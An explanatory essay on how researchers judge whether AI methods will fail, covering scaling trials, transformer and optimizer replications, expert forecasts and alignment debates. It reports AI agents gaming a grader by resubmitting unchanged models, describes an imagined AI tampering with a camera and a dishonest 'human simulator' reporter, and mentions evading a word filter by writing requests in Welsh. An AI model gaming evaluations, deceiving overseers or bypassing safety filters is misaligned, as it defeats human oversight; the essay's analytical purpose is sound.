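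LSTMs were later used in speech recognition and translation services with millions of users. Transformers avoid the long product in another way, since attention connects distant positions directly. Neural networks can therefore learn long-range connections, despite the long list of failures a critic could have cited in 1993. The claim that held up was about recurrent networks that store information by shrinking disturbances, and it was useful because researchers learned from it which property to remove.

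### When small trials mislead

Most laboratories can't afford to test a new architecture at full size, so they compare small versions. This works only if the ranking stays the same as the systems grow. Suppose the error of design A is $2C^{-0.05}$ and that of design B is $3C^{-0.08}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation in some unit. At $C = 1{,}000$, B's error is 22% higher, and a laboratory that stops there will drop it. But B improves faster and overtakes A at about 740,000 units. A second trial at 10,000 units would have shown the gap narrowing to 14%.

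Real architectures do change rank like this. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that a transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. The convolutional networks' inductive bias helped more when data were scarce. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures and found that the best one depended on model size. The ordinary transformer improved most consistently with scale, although it was not the best at every size.

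A small trial may be a poor test of a new architecture, even if it is a fair test of a minor improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments, together with estimates from other papers, explained less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the further gain they could explain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. Many other innovations helped by about the same factor at every size.

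Small trials can also mislead about the reason for a failure. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained small language models on the Tower of Hanoi, and they failed with just two disks. The paper argues that they failed because the solution requires a recursive breakdown that such a model "cannot represent". But two disks take only three moves, which a short lookup table can store. The models more likely failed to learn the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger language model, was nearly perfect with five disks.

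Hardware can also bias a trial. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that ideas often win because they suit the available machines and software rather than because they are better. Neural networks mainly multiply large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors did slowly. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later another team did comparable work with two processor cores and four graphics chips, a type of chip developed for video games. Hooker's example of an idea that may have lost out because of hardware is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. Its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for multiplying tables.

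Supporters of almost any failed idea could blame the hardware, so they need to support that explanation with an estimate. They can count the operations their method needs and estimate how fast a suitable chip would perform them. If the method does worse than others even with the same number of operations, a new chip won't fix the problem. And if the claim is that an approach won't work within a certain budget over the next two years, the slowness of current chips is legitimate evidence for that claim.

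### What makes a failure informative

A failed experiment is most informative when a viable approach would very probably have passed. Bengio and his co-authors' task meets this standard for long-range learning, because a method that can't learn to remember one of two possibilities through noise will be of little use for anything harder. It is much less plausible that general reasoning requires writing 255 moves without tools or mistakes.

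It also matters how hard the experimenters tried to make the approach succeed. One setting can make a large difference. With randomness turned off, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks in Blocks World, but with the usual setting it solved 44% of the four-block puzzles and didn't collapse completely until 30 blocks. An outsider who tries a method once with default settings learns little about its limits. If the method's supporters choose the settings and it still fails, they can't easily blame poor tuning.

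Knowing why an approach failed is more useful than any number of repeated failures, because it lets researchers predict which other versions should fail and which might not. Someone who understood vanishing gradients could predict that a larger network of the same kind would also fail on long sequences, and that a network with a protected memory might succeed. By contrast, nobody has established why reasoning models write less as the puzzles get harder, so it is unclear whether the next round of training will remove the problem.

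When the cause of a failure is unknown, the best substitute is to test the new method at several sizes. If it trails its rival by the same margin or a wider one over a 100-fold increase in computation, the small trial was probably fair. If the gap keeps shrinking, failure at the smallest size is weak evidence that the method will fail at the largest.

Finally, a failure is stronger evidence if someone predicted it. A system that passes 90% of all reasonable tests still has an 88% chance of failing at least one of 20 independent ones, so a critic who searches long enough can usually find a failure. Naming the test beforehand prevents this kind of selection. By this standard, the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues reported has become more credible, because Utsho and colleagues set out to look for it in newer models and found it.

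## Track records and expert predictions

When nobody has tested an idea well, people often judge it by the base rate, which is the share of similar ideas that succeeded. Two records are relevant to AI methods, and they seem to conflict. Most proposed improvements to standard methods don't help, but many famous predictions that something would never work were wrong.

### Modifications that did not help

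Within about three years of the transformer's publication in 2017, researchers had proposed dozens of modifications to it, usually with experiments that showed a gain, but hardly anyone used them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt many of the modifications in one codebase and compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million weights, usually matching it in size or computation. With few exceptions, they kept the hyperparameters the same. These are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

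Most of the modifications made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped were mainly small changes, changes that added weights or computation, and changes that came from the same codebase the study used. This last group suggests that a gain can depend on details of the programming. To check their own versions for mistakes, Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all of them confirmed that the versions were correct.

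The fixed hyperparameters may still have put the new methods at a disadvantage. Narang and colleagues therefore tried 25 other configurations of one modification, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two did better than the first. The best reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.40 to 2.265, but the standard transformer had reached 2.182 after the same number of steps.

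The success rate depends on what counts as a success. In their results, 15 of 51 variants finished with a lower loss than the standard transformer, but some differences were tiny, and several of the 15 had far more weights or ran much more slowly. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, count about five meaningful improvements among more than 40 modifications, or roughly one in eight.

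Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 modifications, mostly newer ones, on models with 1.2 billion weights. They trained the standard model three times from different random starting points to measure how much its test scores varied by luck. Six modifications scored clearly above that range, six clearly below it and seven within it. But if all 19 were useless and each had a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one would look good is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. They therefore set a stricter threshold, which only two modifications passed. One of the two then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion weights.

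However, the results from the larger models also gave some support to the other modifications. Seven that had beaten the standard model at 1.2 billion weights beat it again at 3 billion, including two whose first results could have been due to chance. One of those two now had the highest score, 1.7 percentage points above the standard model. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger standard model only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look good. If the run wasn't unlucky, some of the apparent failures were real improvements that were too small for the first experiment to detect.

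### Speedups that shrank

An optimizer is the procedure for updating a network's weights at each training step. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, but many papers have reported new optimizers that train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning the hyperparameters separately for each. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make a small model train up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore seem twice as fast as AdamW in that recipe without being any better.

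No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The speedup from the best ones shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 7 billion weights and predicted that Muon, one of the best new optimizers, would be slightly worse than AdamW.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) soon gave a reason to doubt this trend, which looks like a clear win for the skeptics. The best hyperparameters change as a model grows, and searching for them again at every size takes a lot of computation, so researchers extrapolate them from small models. Qiu and colleagues worked out rules for doing this with Muon and two other new optimizers. With these rules, all three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion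 weights, but the advantage quickly disappeared as models grew if the rules were wrong.

Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls very slowly as computation increases. If the loss $L$ is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation, then for small changes

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx -\frac{1}{0.05} \cdot \frac{\Delta L}{L}.$$

A tuning mistake that raises the loss by 2% therefore changes the estimated computation needed by about 40%, which is as large as the advantage in dispute.

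The studies used different set-ups, and nobody has fully reconciled them. A third comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to that study's smaller batches of training examples. Meanwhile, the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese language model with about a trillion weights, trained it with a variant of Muon. Poor tuning of either the old or the new method biases a comparison against that method. A skeptic who cites a failed replication should therefore check how the replicators tuned the new method at the largest size.

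### Clarke's law

In 1962 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that if a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, but if he says it is impossible, he is "very probably wrong". People now call this Clarke's first law.

In 1896, the physicist Lord Kelvin, then 72, declined to join the Aeronautical Society and wrote that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any kind of flight except ballooning. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight seven years later.

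Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, is a more instructive example. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon had the idea of a chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one nucleus cause reactions in others. A reactor in Chicago produced a sustained chain reaction in December 1942.

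Rutherford was talking about experiments that fired protons at atoms. He was right that this was a very inefficient way to produce energy, because so few of the protons hit a nucleus. No power station works that way today. His mistake was to extend that judgement to every way of transforming atoms, including ways nobody had thought of yet.

### Variants and families

The two records describe different things. Narang and colleagues tested particular variants, while the statements that made Clarke's law famous were about open families, and a family succeeds if just one of its members does. Suppose that each variant of an idea has a 5% chance of working and that researchers try 50 of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

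$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

Real variants share assumptions, so their chances of success aren't independent. If the central idea is unsound, they may all fail, so the true figure could be far below 92%. Still, a person can bet against each of the 50 variants and expect at least one to succeed without contradicting themselves. Two of the changes that helped in Narang and colleagues' tests are now part of the standard transformer that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline: a different way of normalising the numbers inside the network and a different activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output).

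The dismissals people remember are also a biased sample, because wrong ones are retold more often than correct ones. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or methods of squaring the circle, which means constructing a square of equal area with only a compass and straightedge. The academy was right, although squaring the circle wasn't proved impossible until 1882. Hardly anyone cites this as an example of expert prediction. Most correct dismissals are even less well known, because the idea disappears and nobody writes about the people who ignored it.

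A list of famous mistakes shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it can't show how often, because people may remember wrong dismissals more than right ones. Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 ideas and are wrong about 50. If people remember half of the wrong dismissals and 1% of the right ones, they will remember about 25 wrong ones and 10 right ones. Experts will then seem to have been wrong about 70% of the time, when they were wrong 5% of the time. Famous mistakes in AI include Bar-Hillel's verdict on machine translation and the "sterile" judgement in *Perceptrons*, while the people who doubted that Cyc would acquire common sense are much less well known.

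### Predicting which idea will do better

A better way to measure expert judgement is to ask for predictions about ideas whose results are known but hidden from the judges. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) did this with pairs of research ideas from published papers. A pair might be two methods of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety training). The task was to predict which idea had done better on a set of tests, where random guessing would be right half the time.

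Asked which of two ideas about language processing would work better, experts were right 48.9% of the time. A language model trained on thousands of earlier pairs and able to look up papers was right 64.4% of the time on the same kind of pairs, and 77% on the full collection. Leading models without that training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when they could look up papers. The descriptions of the ideas must therefore contain some information about which will work, but the experts failed to use it.

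This result shouldn't be generalized to every expert judgement. Both ideas in each pair had already appeared in a paper, so the obviously hopeless ones were missing. A researcher who can't tell which of two publishable methods is better may still be good at spotting a bad one.

Another experiment tested what happens to expert ratings when somebody carries out the ideas. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated ideas by a language model as more novel than ideas by human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from one of the two groups, and other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports the average scores for expected and actual effectiveness, on a scale from 1 to 10:

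| Source of the idea | Rating before the work | Rating after the work |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human researchers | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The language model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas finished ahead by a margin too small to be statistically significant. The researchers changed only about three details of the experiments per project and left the proposed methods alone, so their changes explain little of the drop. A more likely cause is that the first reviewers saw no results and often assumed that a method would work. Once there were results, reviewers also paid much more attention to whether the experiments were rigorous.

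Most of the errors in this study were too optimistic, so it doesn't support Clarke's law. But it suggests that people who judge an idea from its description miss problems that appear only when somebody tries it. An expert who rejects an idea from its description alone also lacks the information that comes from trying it.

### Can models judge safety research?

Some research proposals are hard to score even after the work is done, because their value depends on what future AI systems will be like. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built a test from such proposals. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, and asked ten safety researchers to rate them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

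Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after a discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs that met this condition and whose scores differed by at least two points. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time.

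The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points, and nearly all the other models were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Some changed their estimates by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

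None of these figures measures how often anyone was right, because the labels are opinions and no experiment decided between the proposals. If two researchers are each right with probability $p$ and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

For this to equal 77%, $p$ must be about 87% or about 13%, since two people who are usually wrong also tend to agree. For the 53% agreement before discussion and filtering, $p$ would be 62% or 38%. Researchers who share a mistaken belief can often agree on wrong answers. A model whose answers differ from theirs might even be right, although a model whose answers change when the order changes probably isn't.

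The reasons for the disagreements suggest which kinds of judgement could improve. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of them to different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, 21% to different views about what makes a proposal valuable, and 17% to somebody misreading the proposal. The researchers who rated the 15 proposals had 90 minutes to do so and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. This is a fair criticism of the test, but many people dismiss new approaches after less than ten minutes' thought.

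Citations are another possible measure of good research. *TastyBench* tested whether models could predict how fast papers would gain citations, and the models did badly. Its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure, since a paper can be popular for reasons other than quality.

### Surveys and forecasts about AI

Skeptics of language models often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025. About three quarters of the respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about making current methods bigger, though people sometimes report the result as a finding that experts consider language models a dead end. A respondent could answer "unlikely" and still expect a language model with one important modification to succeed. "Unlikely"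 can also mean a probability of 40% or of 1%, and the question gave no deadline.

The survey is good evidence that doubts about scaling were common among researchers, and that anyone who called success certain was ignoring informed disagreement. It is weaker evidence that the doubts were correct, because many respondents had probably read the same papers and heard the same arguments, so the hundreds of answers were not all independent.

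Forecasts with dates and numbers are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd reckons it would have worked well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

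The forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, but models reached 94% by September.

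These results should make people less willing to trust confident forecasts of slow progress. But they cover one period in one field, and faster improvement in the models could alone explain many of the misses. Some forecasters have also been too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Ten years later hospitals still train and employ them. And predicting a result for 2030 that arrives in 2026 is a different mistake from predicting that it will never arrive.

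### How much weight a bare "no" deserves

Suppose an expert looks at a new modification to the transformer and says, without giving a reason, that it won't help. If nine out of ten such modifications don't help, the odds were already 9 to 1 against it. Suppose also that experts like her reject 90% of the modifications that would fail and 60% of those that would work. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so her answer raises the probability of failure from the base rate of 90% to only about 93%.

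If she says the same about an open family that a listener thinks is as likely to succeed as to fail, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the probability of failure from 50% to only 60%. Even that ratio may be too high, because she may be relying on the base rate of one in eight for variants, which doesn't apply to families. An expert who says "no" to every new idea will usually be right about variants, but her likelihood ratio is 1 because her answers don't help a listener tell which ones will work.

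A relevant track record makes an expert's "no" more informative. If her past predictions show that she rejects 90% of the ideas that fail but only 30% of those that work, she is three times as likely to reject an idea that will fail, and her "no" raises an even chance of failure to 75%. The record has to come from similar questions, though. The superforecasters' success with geopolitics didn't carry over to AI. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that automated forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to find out how well they do on other kinds.

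Agreement among experts adds much evidence only if they reached their views separately. If five experts independently predict failure, and each prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, which raises an even chance of failure to 88%. If four of them are repeating the fifth, the combined ratio is still about 1.5, and the chance of failure is 60%. The researchers in *TASTE* rated proposals alone before discussing them, which is sensible for any panel because it records what each person thought before hearing the others.

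The most useful thing an expert can add is a reason others can check. If Rutherford had said only that proton bombardment would never yield useful power because most protons miss the nucleus, a listener could have accepted the argument and then asked whether some other particle would hit more often. Neutrons do, because they have no electric charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel them.

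## When a possible failure is reason enough to drop an approach

A reason that others can check may still show only that an idea could fail. That is true of nearly every research idea, and showing that one must fail takes something close to a proof. People who reject an idea often have evidence that it could fail but talk as if they had evidence that it must. Sometimes the possibility of failure is a serious objection on its own, but researchers disagree about when. They disagree especially in AI alignment, the branch of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, where a method might fail without anyone noticing or too late for anyone to fix it.

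### An argument about bad ideas

In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, posted on LessWrong in September 2022, the alignment researcher johnswentworth estimated that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI". In his experience, most newcomers needed about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work. He said his own first idea had been a common bad one too.

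The commenter moridinamael worried that people were rejecting ideas merely because success was not guaranteed. Perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work. If so, a field that drops each idea when somebody finds a possible flaw would accumulate undeveloped ideas.

In reply, johnswentworth argued that new fields always bring surprises, so a method that isn't robust, meaning one that breaks at the first surprise, will break in practice. He added that people say "we just don't know" about ideas whose close analogues have a long record in the real world. They assume that knowledge has to come from an official experiment, and they mistake evidence that is hard to present for weak evidence.

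Quintin Pope, another commenter, answered that reasoning correctly is very hard even with many experiments and nearly impossible without any. He thought alignment researchers dismissed ideas too quickly and often for wrong reasons. His example was rewarding an AI for making its user smile. He called this a terrible idea that would probably fail, but said nobody had given a clear, mechanistic reason why it was *bound* to fail. johnswentworth agreed that nobody was going to prove that it was, but said the lack of proof hardly mattered for making decisions. If an idea looks unlikely to work, most people should move on, though one or two might keep at it so that the field tries a variety of approaches.

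Pope is right that "probably fails" and "bound to fail" are different claims, and johnswentworth is right that we can decide against an approach without proving that it is bound to fail. An analogy is stronger evidence of failure the more closely it matches the approach. If a shop pays its staff according to customer ratings, some of them will probably pester customers for good ratings, which is a reason to expect trouble from an AI trained to produce smiles. But the staff wanted money before they took the job, whereas training shapes what the AI comes to want, so the analogy could fail in the respect that matters most.

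Radford Neal raised a different problem. Suppose that a newcomer proposes one idea after another and a more experienced person explains why each will fail. One of those explanations may be wrong, but a newcomer who has got used to accepting them is unlikely to find the mistake. Neal thought it was easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor. (johnswentworth replied that he gave his own students little direct feedback for this reason, and wanted them to look for holes in their own plans.)

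### When one flaw is enough

The argument from robustness is stronger when the same flaw would cause many different failures. For example, a filter might block dangerous requests to a chatbot by looking for certain English words. Someone could get past it by writing the request in Welsh. Misspellings, codes and metaphors would work too, so pointing out that few attackers know Welsh doesn't answer the criticism. According to johnswentworth, newcomers often make the mistake of arguing that a particular failure is unlikely without asking what other failures have the same cause.

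Small weaknesses also add up, as errors do in LeCun's formula. A method that faces 20 independent surprises, each with a 10% chance of breaking it, has only about a 12% chance of surviving them all. Like the formula, this figure holds only if nobody repairs anything along the way. Engineers usually do make repairs, which is how most technology became reliable. So "it could fail" is a much stronger objection when the failure would be hidden or irreversible than when people would notice it and could try again.

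A possible failure is a stronger objection to using a method than to studying it. A word filter that fails in Welsh shouldn't be the only protection on a dangerous system, but researchers can still learn from it at little risk.

### The builder and the breaker

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, turned the search for possible failures into a formal method. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the method using the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI controls the building's machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the security camera would show if the AI took a planned series of actions. The AI then carries out a plan whose predicted footage people like.

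Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. The predictor must in some sense take the tampering into account to predict the footage. Christiano and colleagues want to train an additional part, the reporter, to honestly answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They look for a training method through a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a situation where it would produce a dishonest reporter. The first rounds go roughly as follows.

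1. The builder suggests training the reporter on easy cases, in which people are sure what happened, and hoping that it will also be honest in hard ones. The breaker describes two reporters that would both get every easy case right. One translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The other, the "human simulator", works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. They differ only when the footage would fool people, and the training contains no such cases.
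2. The builder adds cases in which a human operator secretly tampers with the camera and then supplies the true answers. A reporter that copies an ordinary observer now makes mistakes. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. If people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, it checks all 100. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.
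3. The builder brings in AI assistants to teach people the missing science. The breaker answers that training a network to predict something may take far less computation than explaining it, so at a realistic cost the predictor could still use facts that nobody had explained to the humans.

The breaker's story only has to be plausible, not likely, but the AI's answer in it must be clearly wrong even though the AI has the information to give a better one. The breaker can assume, for example, that the predictor reasons in a much simpler way than a real network would. Christiano and colleagues write that if a predictor happened to work like that, "our training strategy is not allowed to fail". The builder can challenge the story by asking for details and looking for contradictions. If the story holds up, the builder has to change the proposal or start again.

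One counterexample is enough to drop an approach because the builder wants a method that works in every plausible situation. The worst case is the right standard here because the builder has promised to handle it, though it was the wrong standard for van Rooij and colleagues' claim about human behaviour.

### What the standard gains and loses

Dropping an approach because of a possible failure mainly saves time. Christiano and colleagues say they can test many methods on paper in the time it would take to try one on a computer. They can also study failures that would arise only in AI systems more capable than today's. They fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to invent another.

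The game also partly addresses Neal's worry, because the players examine the objections as well as the proposals. Christiano gives an example from his own work in *My research methodology*. He had rejected a method because an AI might predict the world by simulating it atom by atom, which would leave people unable to find familiar things like diamonds in the simulation. He then noticed that this was impossible, since the AI's own computer is part of the world and couldn't simulate itself in that much detail. He could keep the objection only in a weaker form, in which the AI could still use some simpler model that people would find just as alien.

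The standard's main drawback is that it rules out methods that might work. In the first round, training might produce the honest translator every time. Christiano and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, but a method gets no credit in the game for being likely to succeed. It's also possible that no method can pass. In the report, Christiano put the chance that the problem has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%. In the essay, he gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of disaster.

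Christiano didn't think losing the game made a method useless. He thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only practical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and practical research to go on at once. According to the report, a practical attempt would also probably use some of the simplest ideas that its breaker defeats. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the group's work on the problem with real networks, although nobody has a surefire way to find out what a model believes. A critic who cites a lost round as proof that a method won't work has therefore misunderstood what the game tests.

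### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it would have helped in the forum argument. To accept a theory is to treat it as the best available account of its subject. To pursue it is to work on it, which can be reasonable long before anyone should accept it. In *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), Laudan argues that sixteenth-century astronomers had good reason to work on Copernicus's theory that the Earth circles the Sun, although the evidence favoured its rivals. The theory's later success doesn't mean that people should have accepted it from the start. He says the same of the theory of continental drift in the 1930s.

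Scientists have often worked with theories they did not accept. Whitt points out in *Theory Pursuit* that for most of the nineteenth century, many chemists used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research without accepting it.

Deciding which ideas deserve pursuit is harder. Laudan's rule was to accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is solving them fastest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* objects that nobody knows how to count problems. The motions of the planets, for instance, could be one problem or eight. The rule is also little help with a new idea, which hasn't solved anything yet.

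Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, suggest treating the decision to pursue an idea more like an investment. Researchers should weigh what they might learn, and how likely they are to learn it, against the resources required. They note that a project can be a good investment even if its central idea is wrong. For example, physicists expected experiments at the Large Hadron Collider to be very informative whether or not they found the Higgs boson. Duerr and Fischer don't think people can usually put numbers on these judgements, but an invented example shows how to weigh these factors.

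### What a pilot study is worth

Suppose an idea has a 5% chance of being viable. The full project uses 10 units of resources and returns 100 if the idea is viable and nothing if it isn't. Committing to the project is worth $0.05 \times 100 - 10 = -5$ units on average. This is the calculation behind johnswentworth's advice to move on.

Now suppose that a pilot study costs 0.5. It passes 90% of viable ideas and 10% of non-viable ones, and the researchers go ahead with the full project only after a pass. Three things can happen:

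- The idea is viable and passes (probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%). The project gains 100 − 10 = 90.
- The idea is not viable but passes anyway (probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%). The project loses 10.
- The idea fails the pilot (probability 86%), and the researchers stop.

The plan is therefore worth

$$0.045 \times 90 - 0.095 \times 10 - 0.5 = 2.6.$$

About six times out of seven, the researchers will drop the idea after the pilot. But a pass raises the chance that the idea is viable from 5% to about 32% (0.045 / 0.14), which is high enough to make the full project worthwhile. Someone can therefore believe that an idea will almost certainly fail and still have good reason to spend a little on testing it.

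The result depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change | Value of the plan |
|---|---|
| None | +2.60 |
| The chance of success is 2% | +0.14 |
| The chance of success is 1% | −0.68 |
| The payoff is 50 | +0.35 |
| The pilot costs 4 | −0.90 |
| The pilot passes only 20% of viable ideas | −0.55 |
| The pilot passes 50% of non-viable ideas | −1.20 |
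| Going ahead with a non-viable idea does 50 units of extra damage | −2.15 |

The full project costs a tenth of the payoff, so passing the pilot justifies going ahead only if it raises the chance of success above 10%. It doesn't if the starting chance is 1%, or if the pilot misses most viable ideas or passes half of the bad ones. In those cases the researchers should skip the pilot and save the 0.5 it would cost. Changes to other inputs can favour the idea. For example, if a failed project still taught the researchers something worth 6, even committing without a pilot would be worth $0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 6 - 10 = +0.7$.

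The last row is closest to johnswentworth's concern. If people rely on an alignment method that passed its tests but doesn't work, the wasted money may be the smallest part of the damage. In this example, the plan stops being worthwhile once the extra damage exceeds about 27 units.

In practice nobody knows the 5% starting chance precisely. Before any discussion, the safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed on which of two proposals was better only slightly more often than they would have by random guessing. This makes a small pilot more attractive, since it relies less on first impressions. The plan breaks even at a starting chance of about 1.8%, so someone who estimates 3% and someone who estimates 10% can agree to run it.

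### When trying ideas becomes cheap

In an August 2026 study at Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks. Pilots in this setting cost almost nothing. johnswentworth's list includes "Train an AI to help you design aligned AI" as a version of the most common bad idea.

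Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five public tests. Each test score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new model had closed. The program took the geometric mean of these scores, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero overall. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

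The agents produced 1,601 methods. The top-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further trials mostly held up in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good, the luckiest would score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the unseen test is better evidence than the winning score.

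An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960 plus the computing time for training. One researcher cost up to $1,200 for eight hours and usually produced one untested idea. At those prices, arguing for long about which idea to try first makes little sense. Chen and colleagues also ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well.

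When trials take few resources, a bad idea can be retried until it passes by chance. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by luck. If a pilot passes 10% of bad ideas, a bad idea tested ten times independently has a 65% chance of passing at least once.

The more important limit is that the agents could improve only what the tests measured. When they optimized for a single test, the results didn't generalize. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no test because they are new or rare, and others may appear only after days of work, which would make each trial slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is similarly more optimistic about automating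 research that experiments or formal methods can check than about automating conceptual work.

The study is good evidence that "train an AI to help" was worth pursuing in 2022, even though it was easy to describe ways it could fail. It is much weaker evidence about problems like the SmartVault, where the human simulator would pass any test that people grade by watching the footage. If bad ideas pass a pilot as often as good ones, passing it leaves the chance of success at 5%, however easy the pilot is to run. For such problems, a theoretical counterexample may be the best evidence anyone can get before relying on the method.

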